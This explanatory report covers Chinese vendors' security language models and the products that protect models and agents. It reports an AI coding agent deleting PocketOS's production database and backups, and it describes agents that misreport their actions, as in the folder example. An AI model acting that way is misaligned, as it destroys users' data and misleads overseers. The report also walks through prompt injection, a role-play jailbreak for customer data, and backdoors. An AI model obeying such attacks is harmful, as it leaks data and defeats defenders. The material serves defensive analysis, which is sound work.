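# NSFOCUS and its Chinese rivals in large-model security

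## The five firms and their security language models, from 2023

A language model is a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and can answer questions, summarise documents or write code. A security large model is a language model that a vendor has adapted for cybersecurity work, such as sorting alerts and analysing threats. Chinese cybersecurity companies began selling such models in 2023, and many later also sold products that protect other organisations' AI. NSFOCUS, Qihoo 360, Qi An Xin, Sangfor and Venustech are five of the best known.

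### The companies

NSFOCUS (绿盟科技) is based in Beijing and listed in Shenzhen. Its board secretary told investors that it sells tools for security assessment, attack detection and access control to government bodies and businesses (证券之星, *绿盟科技：以AI大模型技术为核心，围绕数据安全治理与可信数据空间两条主线*, 2026). In *2026 年有望迎经营拐点* (2026), Huatai Securities analysts 郭 and 范 put its 2025 revenue at 2.54 billion yuan, up 7.8%, and its net loss at 45 million yuan.

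Qihoo 360, which Zhou Hongyi founded and chairs, became known for its free antivirus software and browser for home users. The company already had its own general-purpose language model when it began working on security models. *360 upped ante in AI large language model* (Ma, 2023) reported on a new version of the general-purpose model in June 2023.

Qi An Xin (奇安信) sells to government and large companies. 华安证券 (2023), a brokerage, gave Qi An Xin's revenue for the first half of 2023 as 2.48 billion yuan and cited an industry association's estimate that it held 9.83% of the Chinese market, which ranked it first. China Electronics, a government-owned group, backs the company. The general manager of China Electronics called Qi An Xin the group's cybersecurity platform in a speech published in 奇安信's *2024 北京网络安全大会专刊* (2024), an issue of the company's magazine.

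Sangfor (深信服), a Shenzhen company, sells cloud infrastructure as well as security. On the same day in August 2026, it launched two security platforms and several storage and server systems, according to 钛媒体's *深信服发布多款AI新品* (2026).

China Mobile, the state-owned telecoms operator, has been the controlling shareholder of Venustech (启明星辰) since January 2024. None of the other four firms has a parent that is also such a large potential customer. Venustech's revenue rose 9% to 1.24 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, and the company says it will build its security products into China Mobile's communications, computing and AI services, according to 今日热点网's *启明星辰：上半年扣非后净利润同比增136.77% “AI+安全”全栈创新* (2026).

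The first models came out in 2023, when NSFOCUS's revenue fell 36% to 1.68 billion yuan and it lost 977 million yuan. 绿盟科技's *2023年年度报告* (2024), the company's annual report, attributes this to slow spending by customers, smaller budgets in some key industries and longer purchasing procedures. In December 2026, after a burst of market interest in AI security, NSFOCUS told investors that its AI-security business was still at an early stage and brought in a small share of revenue, according to 证券时报's *绿盟科技：AI安全业务尚处于起步阶段 收入占比较小*.

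### Anquan, and two kinds of product

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security". English writing on AI usually uses "safety" for harm that a system causes through its own errors or behaviour, and "security" for protection against deliberate attack. The Chinese word can carry both meanings in a product name or report title, so a translation can mislead. *大模型安全研究报告* (2024) has the English title *Foundation Model Safety Research Report*, but a long chapter covers using models to detect intrusions, classify data and screen text and images. English readers would call most of this security and the rest content moderation.

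The same report divides its subject into the anquan of models themselves and the use of models to provide anquan. Vendors divide their catalogues in much the same way, into "AI for security" (products that use AI to defend computer systems) and "security for AI" (products that protect models and agents). NSFOCUS sells the first kind under the brand Fengyunwei (风云卫) and the second under Qingfengwei (清风卫), which includes AI-SCAN and AI-UTM. 财闻's *绿盟科技：AI安全相关业务产生的收入占公司营业收入的比例较小* (2026) quotes the company describing these brands as its two main product lines.

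By September 2023, Qi An Xin was selling a security model and a "guard" for companies whose staff used chatbots. Yicai Global's *Financial Review U(688561):23H1 Revenue Increases 26% AI + Security Successfully Landed* described the guard as meant to stop staff from pasting in classified information. The screen maker BOE and the carmaker Geely were the first customers.

The second kind of product has since become more ambitious because of agents, which are models that plan steps and use tools or accounts to carry out a task. 金融界's *绿盟科技发布的两款AI智能体安全产品分别用于上线前安全评估与部署后运行防护* (2026) explains that, unlike with a chatbot, the user sets a goal and the agent decides how to reach it and takes the actions. This makes prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's, more dangerous, because an agent may send the company's files to a stranger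 rather than just give a bad answer. The text can be in an ordinary document that the agent opens while working.

### How a model handles one alert

Most of the early products were for the security operations centre, the team that watches alerts from an organisation's firewalls, servers and laptops. Wu Tianhao, who runs NSFOCUS's product business, said in August 2025 that such teams face tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands of raw alerts a day. He said Fengyunwei discards the invalid and repeated ones and recommends about a hundred to handle first. 环球网's *绿盟科技重磅发布AI安全运营新成果,全面驱动智能攻防体系升级* reported both figures, which are the company's own.

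In a hypothetical example, a web server receives a request for a file that lists the machine's user accounts, which no visitor should read. The raw log line contains the time, the sender's internet address, the server's address and the text of the request. A detection rule matches that text and raises an alert. Most alerts of this type come from unsuccessful automated scanning, so a fast filter merges repeated alerts and drops those for attempts that clearly failed.

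The system then gathers context for whatever is left. It checks the sender's address against threat intelligence, a database of addresses, domains and files that earlier attackers used. It also looks up what software the server runs, whether anyone has patched it, and what the server did in the minutes after the request. All of this goes into the model's prompt next to the log line. Engineers call this step retrieval. The model can do little without it, because its training data ends at a past date and never included this customer's network.

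The model then produces a verdict with reasons. If the server replied with an error page, the attack failed and the alert can wait. If the server sent the file and soon opened a connection to the same address, the model should report a probable break-in. 中国网's *报告:360安全大模型行业第一,稳站唯一AI实战应用企业* (2024) lists the tasks of 360's system at this stage as judging the alert, drawing the attack path, comparing threat intelligence, analysing the victim's machine, identifying the attacker, tracing the source and writing a report.

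The last output is a proposed response, such as blocking the address and cutting the server off from the network. A language model can do neither by itself. 新浪科技's *绿盟科技入选 IDC 24 项 AI 赋能安全技术路线图，12 项技术入围，居安全厂商首位* (2026) points out that isolating a network, ending a process or revoking an account takes security equipment that the customer already owns, so what the model can do depends largely on what it can connect to. This favours vendors that have sold firewalls for twenty years. In a cautious set-up a person approves the action, and in a more automated one an agent carries it out.

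In this design, the attacker writes part of what the model reads, so a request could include an instruction to mark the alert as harmless. This would be prompt injection against the defender's own tool. A security model therefore needs some of the protection that its vendor sells for other people's models.

### The first models

Chinese vendors followed foreign firms into security products built on large models. 熊 and 库 (2023), in *信息安全深度剖析6*, a report for Guosen Securities, noted that Microsoft and Google had already released such products and that the big specialist firms abroad were concentrating on security operations. The Chinese firms mostly concentrated on security operations too. In their publicity, they said far more about the data behind their models than about tests of them.

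360 released version 1.0 of its security model in August 2023. According to 中国网, the company started from its general-purpose model, Zhinao, and trained it further on text from nearly twenty years of records of attack techniques, software flaws and viruses. The product is a set of six smaller models. *360 Group invest in cybersecurity large models* (Ma, 2024) lists their tasks as attack detection, operational management, tracing, knowledge management, data protection, and code security with vulnerability analysis.

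NSFOCUS followed at the start of September with NSFGPT, which it sells in China as Fengyunwei. *NSFocus harnesses AI to bolster network security* (Fan, 2023) reported the launch but gave neither the model's size nor any test results. The chief technology officer, Ye Xiaohu, described a system to assist decisions in security operations, detection and response, and to answer questions about cybersecurity. NSFOCUS's *NSFGPT* says that the underlying model, SecLLM, learned from a "massive amount of professional security knowledge" and that the product draws on twenty years of work in network security and ten in AI.

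Sangfor's Security GPT was already in its second version by then, and 熊 and 库 counted more than 50 customers trying it out. Sangfor's *Where GenAI Meets Cybersecurity* claims eight years of development and data from over 20,000 devices in use. Those eight years must include a good deal of machine learning from before the chatbot era. Analysts question the system through a chat window.

Qi An Xin published the most numbers. It released its model in August 2023 under the name Q-GPT, later changed to QAX-GPT. 华安证券 repeated the claim that the model worked 16 times as efficiently as a human expert and that one machine, running around the clock, could replace 70 experts. The second figure seems to be derived from the first, since a machine runs 168 hours a week against a person's 40, or 4.2 times as long, and 16 times 4.2 is about 67. If so, the figure of 70 measures speed and working hours, not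 how often the model's verdicts are right.

Later versions of the claim gave different numbers. Xinhua's *Across China* (2023) reported that an employee at a trade fair that September compared the product to more than 60 experts. Qi An Xin's president compared it to 50 to 60 engineers in June 2024, three months after the firm put it on general sale, as Chen (2024) reported in *QAX-GPT Security Robot goes on sale for the whole industry*.

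奇安信's magazine stated in 2024 that QAX-GPT judged real incidents with 100% accuracy and could remove over 80% of invalid alerts. The passage does not give the number of incidents or define a correct judgement. The magazine gives more detail for QDE, the company's AI virus scanner, reporting a detection rate of 97.9% and a false-alarm rate of 0.009% in a test on 1.32 million samples. Two months later, Xinhua's *Chinese enterprises fight AI hackers with robotic guardians* (2024) made a more modest claim for QAX-GPT, describing its judgement as close to that of an intermediate-level expert. The product's user terms, 奇安信's *模型备案提示说明*, state that the output is for reference only, that the company cannot fully guarantee its accuracy, and that users should verify it. Nearly every language model has similar terms, so they do not prove that the 100% figure is false, but they leave the customer with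 the risk of relying on it without checking.

Venustech stands out for working with its parent, China Mobile. It has been building a base model for cybersecurity with Jiutian, China Mobile's AI company, 今日热点网 reported. Venustech supplies its own security datasets, and China Mobile contributes its experience with large models.

### Who was ahead?

CCID Consulting (赛迪顾问), a research firm with ties to China's industry ministry, put 360 first in an early ranking of eight vendors for 2023. The report covered the five firms above plus DAS-Security, Topsec and Knownsec. It compared them on three layers: technology (data, computing power and algorithms), capability (how well a model handles security tasks) and application (what the vendor had built on top of the model).

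The 中国网 article of March 2024 that publicized the result reads like an advertisement for 360. It gives no scores or weights and describes no test of the eight models on the same alerts. A framework that counts data and computing power also tends to favor big internet companies, whether or not their models catch more attacks. The article's headline calls 360 the only firm with AI in practical use, which is hard to reconcile with the contracts Qi An Xin signed with BOE and Geely the year before. The ranking is reasonable evidence that 360 had large resources, but weak evidence about anything else.

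### The models by 2026

At the end of July 2024, Zhou announced that customers who bought 360's standard products would get its security model free, and that existing customers would get it as an upgrade, Ma reported. This made it harder for rivals to justify charging separately for their models.

The products moved from answering analysts' questions towards doing their work. According to 钛媒体, several agents in Sangfor's August 2026 platform share the work of detecting, investigating and handling an incident, using data collected directly from devices, networks and user accounts. Venustech sells "digital employees" under the name Anxing and says they replace a large amount of repetitive labour.

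NSFOCUS rebuilt Fengyunwei in 2025. According to 环球网, it added DeepSeek, the Chinese open-weight model, as a second base model beside its own and put a set of agents on top. This is a sensible division of labour, and a sign that a security firm of NSFOCUS's size gains little from competing with general-purpose AI laboratories on general ability.

In October 2026 the market research firm IDC published a roadmap of 24 AI technologies for cybersecurity software in China. It classed eight as transformative, twelve as incremental and four as opportunistic. IDC named NSFOCUS as a recommended vendor for twelve of them: five transformative, six incremental and one opportunistic. No other security company appeared as often, according to the 新浪科技 (Sina Tech) article, which ends by praising Fengyunwei and Qingfengwei and was probably written with NSFOCUS's help. The roadmap places technologies on an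 adoption curve and does not score products, so the count measures the breadth of NSFOCUS's range. Some of the twelve technologies are also far from ordinary use. IDC puts the AI-driven active defence platform at the evaluation stage, with high risk and four to five years before the market matures.

Another of the twelve is the "security digital employee". Unlike an assistant, which looks things up for an analyst, it continuously runs detection, response, compliance checks and vulnerability management, and closes some incidents on its own. The drawback, according to the article, is that each digital employee is a new account with high privileges, and anyone who steals its credentials or corrupts its instructions gets those privileges too.

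Cost is the other obstacle to handing such work to models, since a system that reads every alert has to be cheap and fast. The approach in the 新浪科技 article sends frequent, simple tasks to small models and keeps larger ones for hard cases. Qi An Xin took a step in this direction at a Huawei conference in September 2026, where it presented a smaller version of QAX-GPT. This version has 7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, down from 32 billion. At the common precision of two bytes per parameter, the reduction cuts the memory needed for the model itself from about 64 gigabytes to 14, which matters to government offices and companies that must keep their data on their own machines.

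The company says the smaller model keeps 98.43% of the original's performance at judging alerts (紫牛新闻, *奇安信联合华为昇腾发布智能体安全联合解决方案*, 2026), but the article does not give the original's score, which is needed to judge how good the smaller model is. If performance here means accuracy, then even with a perfect original, the smaller model would misjudge about 1,600 of the 100,000 alerts a large customer can receive in a day.

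## Content rules and the products that guard models, 2023 to 2025

China's rules for public chatbots took effect in August 2023, the same month 360 and Qi An Xin released their first security models. Anyone offering a chatbot to the public now had to keep its output within what Chinese law and regulators permit, which vendors call content compliance. The rules gave companies without their own moderation teams a reason to buy tests and filters, which security vendors could sell in addition to their models.

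### What the rules require

The Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023. The measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, but not to models that an organisation uses only internally. An earlier draft required every public service to apply for a security assessment before launch. The final version, according to the Library of Congress (2023), requires this only of services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities". That phrase is broad enough to cover most chatbots open to the public.

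Providers must also file these services with the regulator. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that, by the regulator's count, 748 services had completed national filing by the end of 2025, 446 of them that year. Another 435 products had registered locally, a process for applications that call a model someone else has already filed.

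The Interim Measures do not explain how to tell whether a chatbot is safe enough. TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, supplied the details in February 2024 in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). Providers are to assess their services against these requirements and submit the report when they file. A national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 and kept most of the numerical requirements. GB/T standards are recommended, but this one supports the filing process, so a provider that ignored it would be taking a risk. Qihoo 360, Sangfor and Venustech's parent, China Mobile, helped to draft it. NSFOCUS, Qi An Xin and Venustech itself are not on the list of drafters.

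Both documents list the same 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", a heading that takes in subversion of state power, terrorism, pornography and harmful false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, gender or health. Five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are harms to other people's rights, including their privacy and reputation. The last two are wrong answers and useless answers in services where these matter most, such as medicine and finance. Providers have to prepare a keyword list and three banks of questions, with these minimum sizes:

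| Material | Minimum size | Minimum coverage | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 10,000 | 200 for each "core values" risk, 100 for each kind of discrimination | Weekly |
| Questions that test the model's output | 2,000 | 50 for each risk in those two groups, 20 for each of the other 14 risks | Monthly |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 20 for each risk in the same two groups | Monthly |
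| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 20 for each of 13 topics | Monthly |

A model has to answer nearly all of the questions in the last bank, whose topics include China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". This stops a provider from passing with a model that refuses every political question.

Most of the list concerns what a model writes. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a May 2024 draft of the standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024). In its introduction, CSET describes the main aim as preventing content that the Communist Party finds objectionable, from pornography and defamation to criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. TC260-003 also told providers to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for the use of AI to make malware or biological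 and chemical weapons. It set no test for any of this. The 2025 standard dropped the chapter containing these instructions but added a duty to inspect models regularly for backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

### A filing test with numbers

Suppose a company has trained its own model for a public travel chatbot. Its staff read 4,000 randomly chosen items from the training data. To pass, no more than 160 of them (4%) may contain the listed content. An automated check of at least a tenth of the data lowers the limit to 2%.

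They then draw 1,000 questions from the test bank and put them to the model. Reviewers find that 62 of the answers contain one of the 31 risks, so 93.8% are acceptable, above the required 90%. Software marks the answers to a second draw of 1,000 questions, using keywords and a classifier. It finds 85 bad answers, so the model passes again with 91.5% acceptable.

The refusal test is harder to pass because it sets two limits. The chatbot must refuse at least 285 (95%) of the 300 questions it should refuse, and no more than 15 (5%) of the 300 it should answer. It refuses 291 of the first set but also 21 of the second, so it fails. The engineers retrain it to refuse less. On the next run it refuses only 12 of the questions it should answer, but it also refuses only 283 of those it should refuse, two fewer than required.

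With 300 questions, a model that wrongly refuses 7% of such questions in general would still pass by luck about one time in ten. A bigger weakness is that the provider assembles its own question bank and, under TC260-003, may run the assessment itself, as long as the people responsible sign the report. Vendors can supply harder question banks, but a provider that only wants to get through filing has little reason to ask for one, since an easy bank produces a good score.

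The 90% threshold applies to the model's raw output, so a filter placed after the model cannot help it pass. The provider needs a testing tool to pass the assessment and a filter to catch bad answers after launch. The test questions are deliberately provocative, so ordinary users should see far fewer bad answers than one in ten, but a service with millions of users would still produce many.

The standard also requires providers to screen what users type and suspend persistent offenders. TC260-003 put the limit at three forbidden inputs in a row or five in a day. The 2025 standard lets each provider set its own limit and announce it.

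### The rush to install DeepSeek

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a strong language model that anyone could download and run. Within weeks, government offices, banks, hospitals and more than 20 companies owned by the central government had connected to DeepSeek's models, according to the February issue of Qi An Xin's company magazine (2025). The filing rules did not apply to such systems if they served only staff, so these could go live without a regulator seeing any test results.

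The magazine reported a scan that found 8,971 servers running Ollama, a free program for running language models on one's own machines. Of these, 6,449 were active, and 88.9% of the active ones let anyone connect without a password. A stranger could use such a server's computing power, read its data or delete its model. The magazine also reported that people had already used automated scripts to find open DeepSeek servers and had crashed some by overloading them.

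The scan does not support the claim the magazine's editor drew from it, that 88.9% of privately deployed models were running "naked" on the internet. It covered only Ollama servers reachable from outside, so it would have missed models kept on internal networks or run with other software. The share for all private deployments is unknown and probably much lower. Several thousand open servers are still a problem, but they can be secured without a new AI product, using a password or an ordinary firewall rule.

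In a test attack described in the same issue, Qi An Xin's team got into a large company through a previously unknown flaw in an internet-facing system. Another such flaw let them take over the gateway administrators use to reach internal machines. They then gained control of the software that manages the company's containers (isolated packages in which programs run) and finally of the container that held the language model. An attacker who controlled that container could read the model's data or change its behaviour, and a filter on users' prompts would not detect it.

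### AI-SCAN and AI-UTM

NSFOCUS showed its products for protecting models at a launch event in Beijing in 2025. The company's *Building a Full-Lifecycle Defense System for Large Language Model Security* (2025) puts compliance first and leaves prompt design, fine-tuning and data security for later stages. That order matches the market, since 数世咨询, a Chinese consultancy that surveyed vendors of model protection, found that demand had started to grow quickly in 2025, driven mainly by compliance.

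AI-SCAN tests a model before launch. Its more than 100,000 test cases cover forbidden content and 21 types of attack, including prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's restrictions). The tool sends these to the model and grades the answers by matching text, running an automated evaluation or checking for a refusal. Customers can import their own questions, and NSFOCUS says one task takes less than half an hour. The library is 50 times the size of the standard's minimum test bank, but size is a poor guide to difficulty because rewordings of the same question can count as separate cases.

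The tool also checks the model's files, in 15 formats, for backdoors and looks for known flaws in more than 450 components of the surrounding software, including Ollama and Ray, a system that spreads AI work over many machines. Qi An Xin's magazine reports that attackers broke into thousands of servers over seven months by exploiting Ray, whose developers had assumed that customers would run it only on protected networks. It also reports that the security firm JFrog found at least 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Some of them gave an attacker control of any machine that loaded them. 360 found nearly 40 flaws in programs that run or connect language models, such as llama.cpp and Dify.

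AI-UTM is a model firewall, a gateway that checks the traffic into and out of a language model after launch and blocks anything that breaks its rules. NSFOCUS describes its functions in enough detail to trace a hypothetical prompt through it. In this example, a bank has placed AI-UTM in front of its customer chatbot. A user spends several messages building up a story about a forgetful bank clerk, then asks the chatbot to play the clerk and read out the last customer's phone number.

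The request goes to AI-UTM, a gateway that hides the model's real address. It checks the user's access key and looks for ordinary web attacks in the request. It also gives the request one of three levels of computing priority (guaranteed, ordinary or restricted), so that a flood of long prompts cannot use up the capacity that important customers need.

The content filter first checks the message against a list of more than 300,000 sensitive words, 30 times the standard's minimum. This takes milliseconds and finds nothing, because "clerk" and "phone number" are harmless words. The company's NSFGPT model then analyzes the message's meaning. This can catch forbidden content disguised by odd spellings or roundabout wording, but a single line of role-play may still look innocent. The last check uses a context window of 128,000 tokens, or word fragments, about the length of a novel. With the earlier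 messages included, the story looks like an attempt to get customer data, and AI-UTM should block it.

If the prompt gets through, AI-UTM can attach instructions that limit what the model does with it, and it checks the model's answer for sensitive information. NSFOCUS puts the accuracy of this last check above 99% but does not describe the test behind the figure. The company also advertises millisecond responses for the product as a whole. Checking a prompt against a word list can be that fast, but a language model generally can't read a long conversation in that time, so either most traffic never reaches NSFGPT or the figure leaves out the slower checks.

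AI-UTM can take AI-SCAN's results directly and turn them into protection rules. If AI-SCAN found that the bank's model often failed against the clerk story, AI-UTM could start blocking such stories while the engineers retrained the model. NSFOCUS does not describe an automatic way to send data from AI-UTM back to AI-SCAN, but staff could manually import prompts from AI-UTM's audit log into AI-SCAN as new questions. Without a step like this, the test library would depend on NSFOCUS to keep up with what attackers are trying.

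A separate NSFOCUS product page, *Securing the AI Revolution*, recommends an inventory of every component in an AI system and tight limits on what each agent may access. It also recommends professional services for compliance audits and manual content review, so the company does not present its software alone as enough to satisfy the regulator.

### The rival products

360 released a white paper on the security of large models at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen on 8 November 2025. Fan (2025), in *Security of large models crucial to bolster AI application*, reported that it combined protection around a model with security built into the platform that runs it. A product called the model guard provides the protection around the model. 环球网 reported that 360 builds the platform security into its knowledge base, its platform for creating agents and the program staff use to access them.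 Only customers who buy those products get the built-in security.

Qi An Xin recommends that customers first have the model and its components assessed, then add safeguards and access controls, and later separate the model's systems from the rest of the network. This approach is broader than filtering prompts, and the break-in described above is a good argument for it. 360 and Qi An Xin both contributed to China Unicom's *人工智能安全治理白皮书（2025）* (2025), a white paper on AI security governance, so some overlap in their approaches is unsurprising.

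| Function | NSFOCUS | 360 | Qi An Xin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before launch | AI-SCAN | Risk-assessment part of the model guard | Assessment of the model and its components |
| Checking prompts and answers | AI-UTM | Content part of the model guard | Safeguards added alongside the model |
| Securing the surrounding software | AI-SCAN's component and backdoor scans | Software part of the model guard | Hardening of servers and containers |
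| Controlling access and agents | Access keys, computing limits and audit logs in AI-UTM | Agent part of the model guard, plus controls in 360's own platforms | Access controls and network separation |

The four parts of 360's guard are AI agents, according to 环球网, an approach the company's slogan describes as using models to govern models. NSFOCUS does the same when it has NSFGPT read prompts. This handles disguised wording better than a word list does, but the checking model can also make mistakes, and an attacker can write prompts meant to fool both models.

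Venustech's MAF is a model firewall and so competes most directly with AI-UTM. Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, also sells a model firewall. Its documentation lists access rules, limits on computing use, prompt checks and custom word lists, which cover much of what AI-UTM does. A customer who already rents models from a cloud company can switch on such a filter without calling in a security vendor, so NSFOCUS and its rivals are best placed with customers who run models on their own machines.

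### How well do the filters work?

The best-known figure for these products is MAF's block rate of above 98% against the "OWASP LLM Top 10", which CFi.CN's *启明星辰Q3营收提速 中移协同+AI安全双轮驱动* (2026) cites from recent broker research. The Top 10, published by the non-profit group OWASP, lists categories of risk for applications built on language models, but it has no official set of attacks to run against a firewall. A traffic filter cannot simply block some of these risks, such as flawed components or agents with too much authority. The 98% therefore depends on which attacks the testers chose, and the article does not describe them.

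Venustech's 98% and NSFOCUS's 99%, even if accurate, measure only the share of attacks blocked. Neither comes with a false-alarm rate, which a buyer would need to choose between the products. Suppose a firewall handles 100,000 messages a day, of which 100 are attacks. If it blocks 98% of the attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless messages, it blocks 98 attacks and 999 harmless messages, so about nine in ten of the messages it blocks are harmless.

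Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of getting through, 50 attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent. A filter that blocks one version of a prompt may also block the other 49, but an attacker who learns from each refusal can succeed much more often than independent attempts would. Suspending users after a few forbidden inputs, as the standard requires, helps limit repeated attempts, though an attacker can open another account.

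Some outside evidence shows how much an attacker's knowledge matters, although it comes from tests of models' built-in safeguards, not the Chinese firewalls. Qi An Xin's magazine reports that Amazon researchers made tiny changes to spoken prompts to get harmful answers from speech models. They succeeded up to 90% of the time with full access to a model, but only 10% of the time when they tried the same recordings on models they could not inspect. A customer who can keep a filter's details secret therefore gains some protection, but a 10% success rate is still high for an attack that is so easy to repeat.

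Having some kind of filter is easier to justify. The magazine also cites tests in which DeepSeek's model failed 86% of prompt-injection attempts, and a Cisco test of R1 in which every attack succeeded. An organisation that installed R1 in early 2025 could not rely on the model to resist such attacks, and even a mediocre firewall would have stopped some of them. Research has generally found that guardrails do worse on reworded attacks than on familiar ones, and that stricter settings block more harmless questions. The Chinese standard requires providers to measure both kinds of error when they test a model, but it sets no similar test for firewalls.

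## Agents, vulnerability hunting and sales in 2026

Model firewalls such as AI-UTM and Venustech's MAF check text, but an agent can delete files, move money or change a customer's record after a harmless conversation. In 2026 NSFOCUS, Qi An Xin, Sangfor and Venustech all released products meant to control what agents do.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database and stored backups of PocketOS, an American company that makes software for car-rental businesses. The agent was working on a problem in the company's test environment and used a credential with far too many permissions. According to 金融界, the deletion took about nine seconds.

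The founder, Jer Crane, published his account on 25 April, saying that three months of customer data was gone. He blamed the coding tool Cursor and the model behind it, Claude Opus. Baba Aissa (2026) reported in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* that people online mostly blamed Crane. The loss turned out to be temporary, according to Wicho (2026) in *Cruce de cables*.

Nobody had attacked PocketOS. The task was ordinary engineering work, so a prompt filter had nothing to catch, and the deletion was a valid request made with a valid credential. To stop it, a filter would have needed information about which database was the real one and whether this agent should have had access to it. A company keeps that information in its accounts and permissions, and a filter cannot recover it from the wording of a prompt.

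Crane's critics had a point, because the cheapest fix does not require an AI product. Restricting the credential to the test environment would have prevented the deletion, and keeping backups that the credential could not access would have made it much less serious. A large company has more reason to buy such a product, because its staff may have installed hundreds of agents without telling anyone and nobody can check every credential by hand.

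### What the new products check

A company that uses AI agents first has to find out which ones it has. Sangfor's platform for protecting AI, launched on 28 August, looks for AI applications and gives them identities, 钛媒体 reported. NSFOCUS has a similar discovery tool, which also records what each agent calls and how its settings change. An agent that uses an engineer's account gets all of the engineer's rights, so a separate account lets the company give it fewer.

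Sangfor says its platform checks whether an agent's operation is permitted before it enters a business system. A rule limiting the coding agent to changes in the test environment would have saved PocketOS if it had been enforced in advance. An alert would have come too late for a human to act, because the incident lasted only nine seconds. Any such checkpoint works only on requests that pass through it. If an agent finds a spare credential in a file and calls the cloud provider directly, the request bypasses a gateway in front of the company's own systems.

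Agents also load "skills", packages of instructions and code for particular tasks. Using a skill from a stranger is about as risky as installing a stranger's phone app. Qi An Xin's SafeSkill monitors and hosts skills, and a very large technology group, which the company did not name, has installed it, according to 证券时报's *奇安信AI安全新品SafeSkill落地某超大型科技集团*. NSFOCUS checks skills by analysing their code, running it in a sandbox (an isolated environment), comparing it with threat intelligence and using a language model to help judge the result. According to NSFOCUS's half-year report, these checks target threats including data leaks, hidden instructions, poisoned software components and attacks spread over several turns of a conversation.

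Venustech released three agent-security products in the first half of the year, aimed at new risks such as poisoned plugins and abuse of permissions, 今日热点网 reported. Checking plugins or skills would probably not have helped PocketOS, where an ordinary tool with too much access caused the problem.

AI-DR, which NSFOCUS launched on 12 October, monitors agents while they run. The company's monitoring method, described in its half-year report, collects data at two levels. Plugins and hooks in the agent's software capture its conversations and tool calls, while a Linux feature called eBPF captures what the operating system does. An investigator can compare the two to check the agent's account of its work, which may be wrong. For example, the agent might report that it tidied a folder when the operating system data show that it deleted the folder.

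Sangfor goes further and tries to infer an agent's intent. This is probably the hardest function to get right, since deleting a database is sometimes exactly what the engineer wants. The monitor has to stop harmful actions rather than only log them, without blocking so many legitimate ones that staff soon get annoyed and switch it off.

Sangfor and NSFOCUS both offer audit records of what agents did. These records could help settle a dispute like the one between Crane and his critics by showing which credential the agent used and what it had permission to do, though they can't restore a lost database.

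NSFOCUS also sells a tool for testing systems before launch. Tianyuan Zhiheng (天元智衡), released on the same day as AI-DR, is an AI agent that acts as a red team, attacking a system with its owner's consent to find weaknesses. Guo Guangzheng, a product manager at NSFOCUS, drew on tests in real environments to describe three groups of risks in agents similar to OpenClaw, a well-known open-source agent: those common to all forms of such agents, those that come from skills, and those that involve an agent escaping its sandbox. A red-team test before launch could have warned PocketOS, but only if the company had given the test agent the same credentials as the real one.

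In November, leading manufacturers and carmakers were still testing Qi An Xin's agent management platform and AI security gateway. The company expected the trials to produce sizeable orders and revenue in the fourth quarter, according to 金融界's *奇安信前三季度AI相关产品订单总额超5000万元，预计四季度POC测试转化为AI产品规模化订单及收入* (2026).

There is little outside evidence about how well any of this works. In April 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, evaluated protection for OpenClaw-type agents, and NSFOCUS was in the first group of companies to pass. The half-year report mentions the pass but gives no score. As with the model firewalls, a buyer would also need a false-alarm rate.

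These products are also limited in scope. *2026年10月30日投资者关系活动记录表* (2026), the record of a call between Venustech (启明星辰) and investors, divides AI risks into three classes: faults of the AI itself, such as making things up; risks in the environment where people use it; and wider effects, such as ethical problems. Venustech says its products for protecting AI mainly deal with the risks in the environment. PocketOS's broad credential was a risk of this kind, but its agent also chose a terrible way to do its job. The new products can take away the credential, but they do not improve the agent's choices.

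### The race to find flaws

Chinese vendors were also competing to use AI to find software flaws. They were responding to Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find flaws and work out by itself how to combine them in an attack. At a conference in Beijing, Zhou Hongyi presented two tools that 360 had built to rival it. Tulongfeng looks for flaws, and Yitianzhen automates defence. The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* reports Zhou's claim that Tulongfeng had found 3,432 flaws by June 2026. He estimated that the best Chinese models were 20 to 30 percent behind the most capable Western ones. 360 tries to make up the difference by giving its agents security expertise and automated tools.

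The Decoder pointed out that nobody could verify these claims without independent tests. Even a correct count would be hard to interpret, because flaws differ in severity. One that lets a stranger take over a bank's servers matters more than many that crash an obscure program. A raw total can also include duplicates and false alarms.

CyberGym, a benchmark that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2025, contains 1,507 known flaws from 188 open-source projects. In its main test, a system gets a description of a flaw and the unrepaired code, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw in that code but not in the repaired version. The check is automatic, so the score doesn't depend on a vendor's claims. But a high score mainly shows that a system can reproduce a flaw that someone has already found and described, while Tulongfeng is supposed to find unknown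 flaws. Better evidence of that ability would be a list of flaws it discovered that the software's makers had confirmed and fixed.

Zhou defended the project by arguing that mutual deterrence has prevented nuclear war between nuclear powers and works the same way in cybersecurity. He called Mythos's abilities the "cyber-nuclear weapons" of the AI era and said China needed an "equivalent strategic deterrent capability". He also warned of "one-sided transparency", in which the United States scans Chinese systems for flaws while China cannot see its own.

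The warning about transparency is more convincing than the analogy. A defender who finds a flaw first can repair it, which is a good reason to build Tulongfeng whether or not it deters anyone. But a flaw is useful as a threat only while it stays unrepaired. Unlike a missile, a flaw that China kept in reserve would also leave Chinese users exposed, because Chinese and American organisations run much of the same software. The argument therefore depends on what happens to the flaws after 360 finds them, which cannot be determined from the total.

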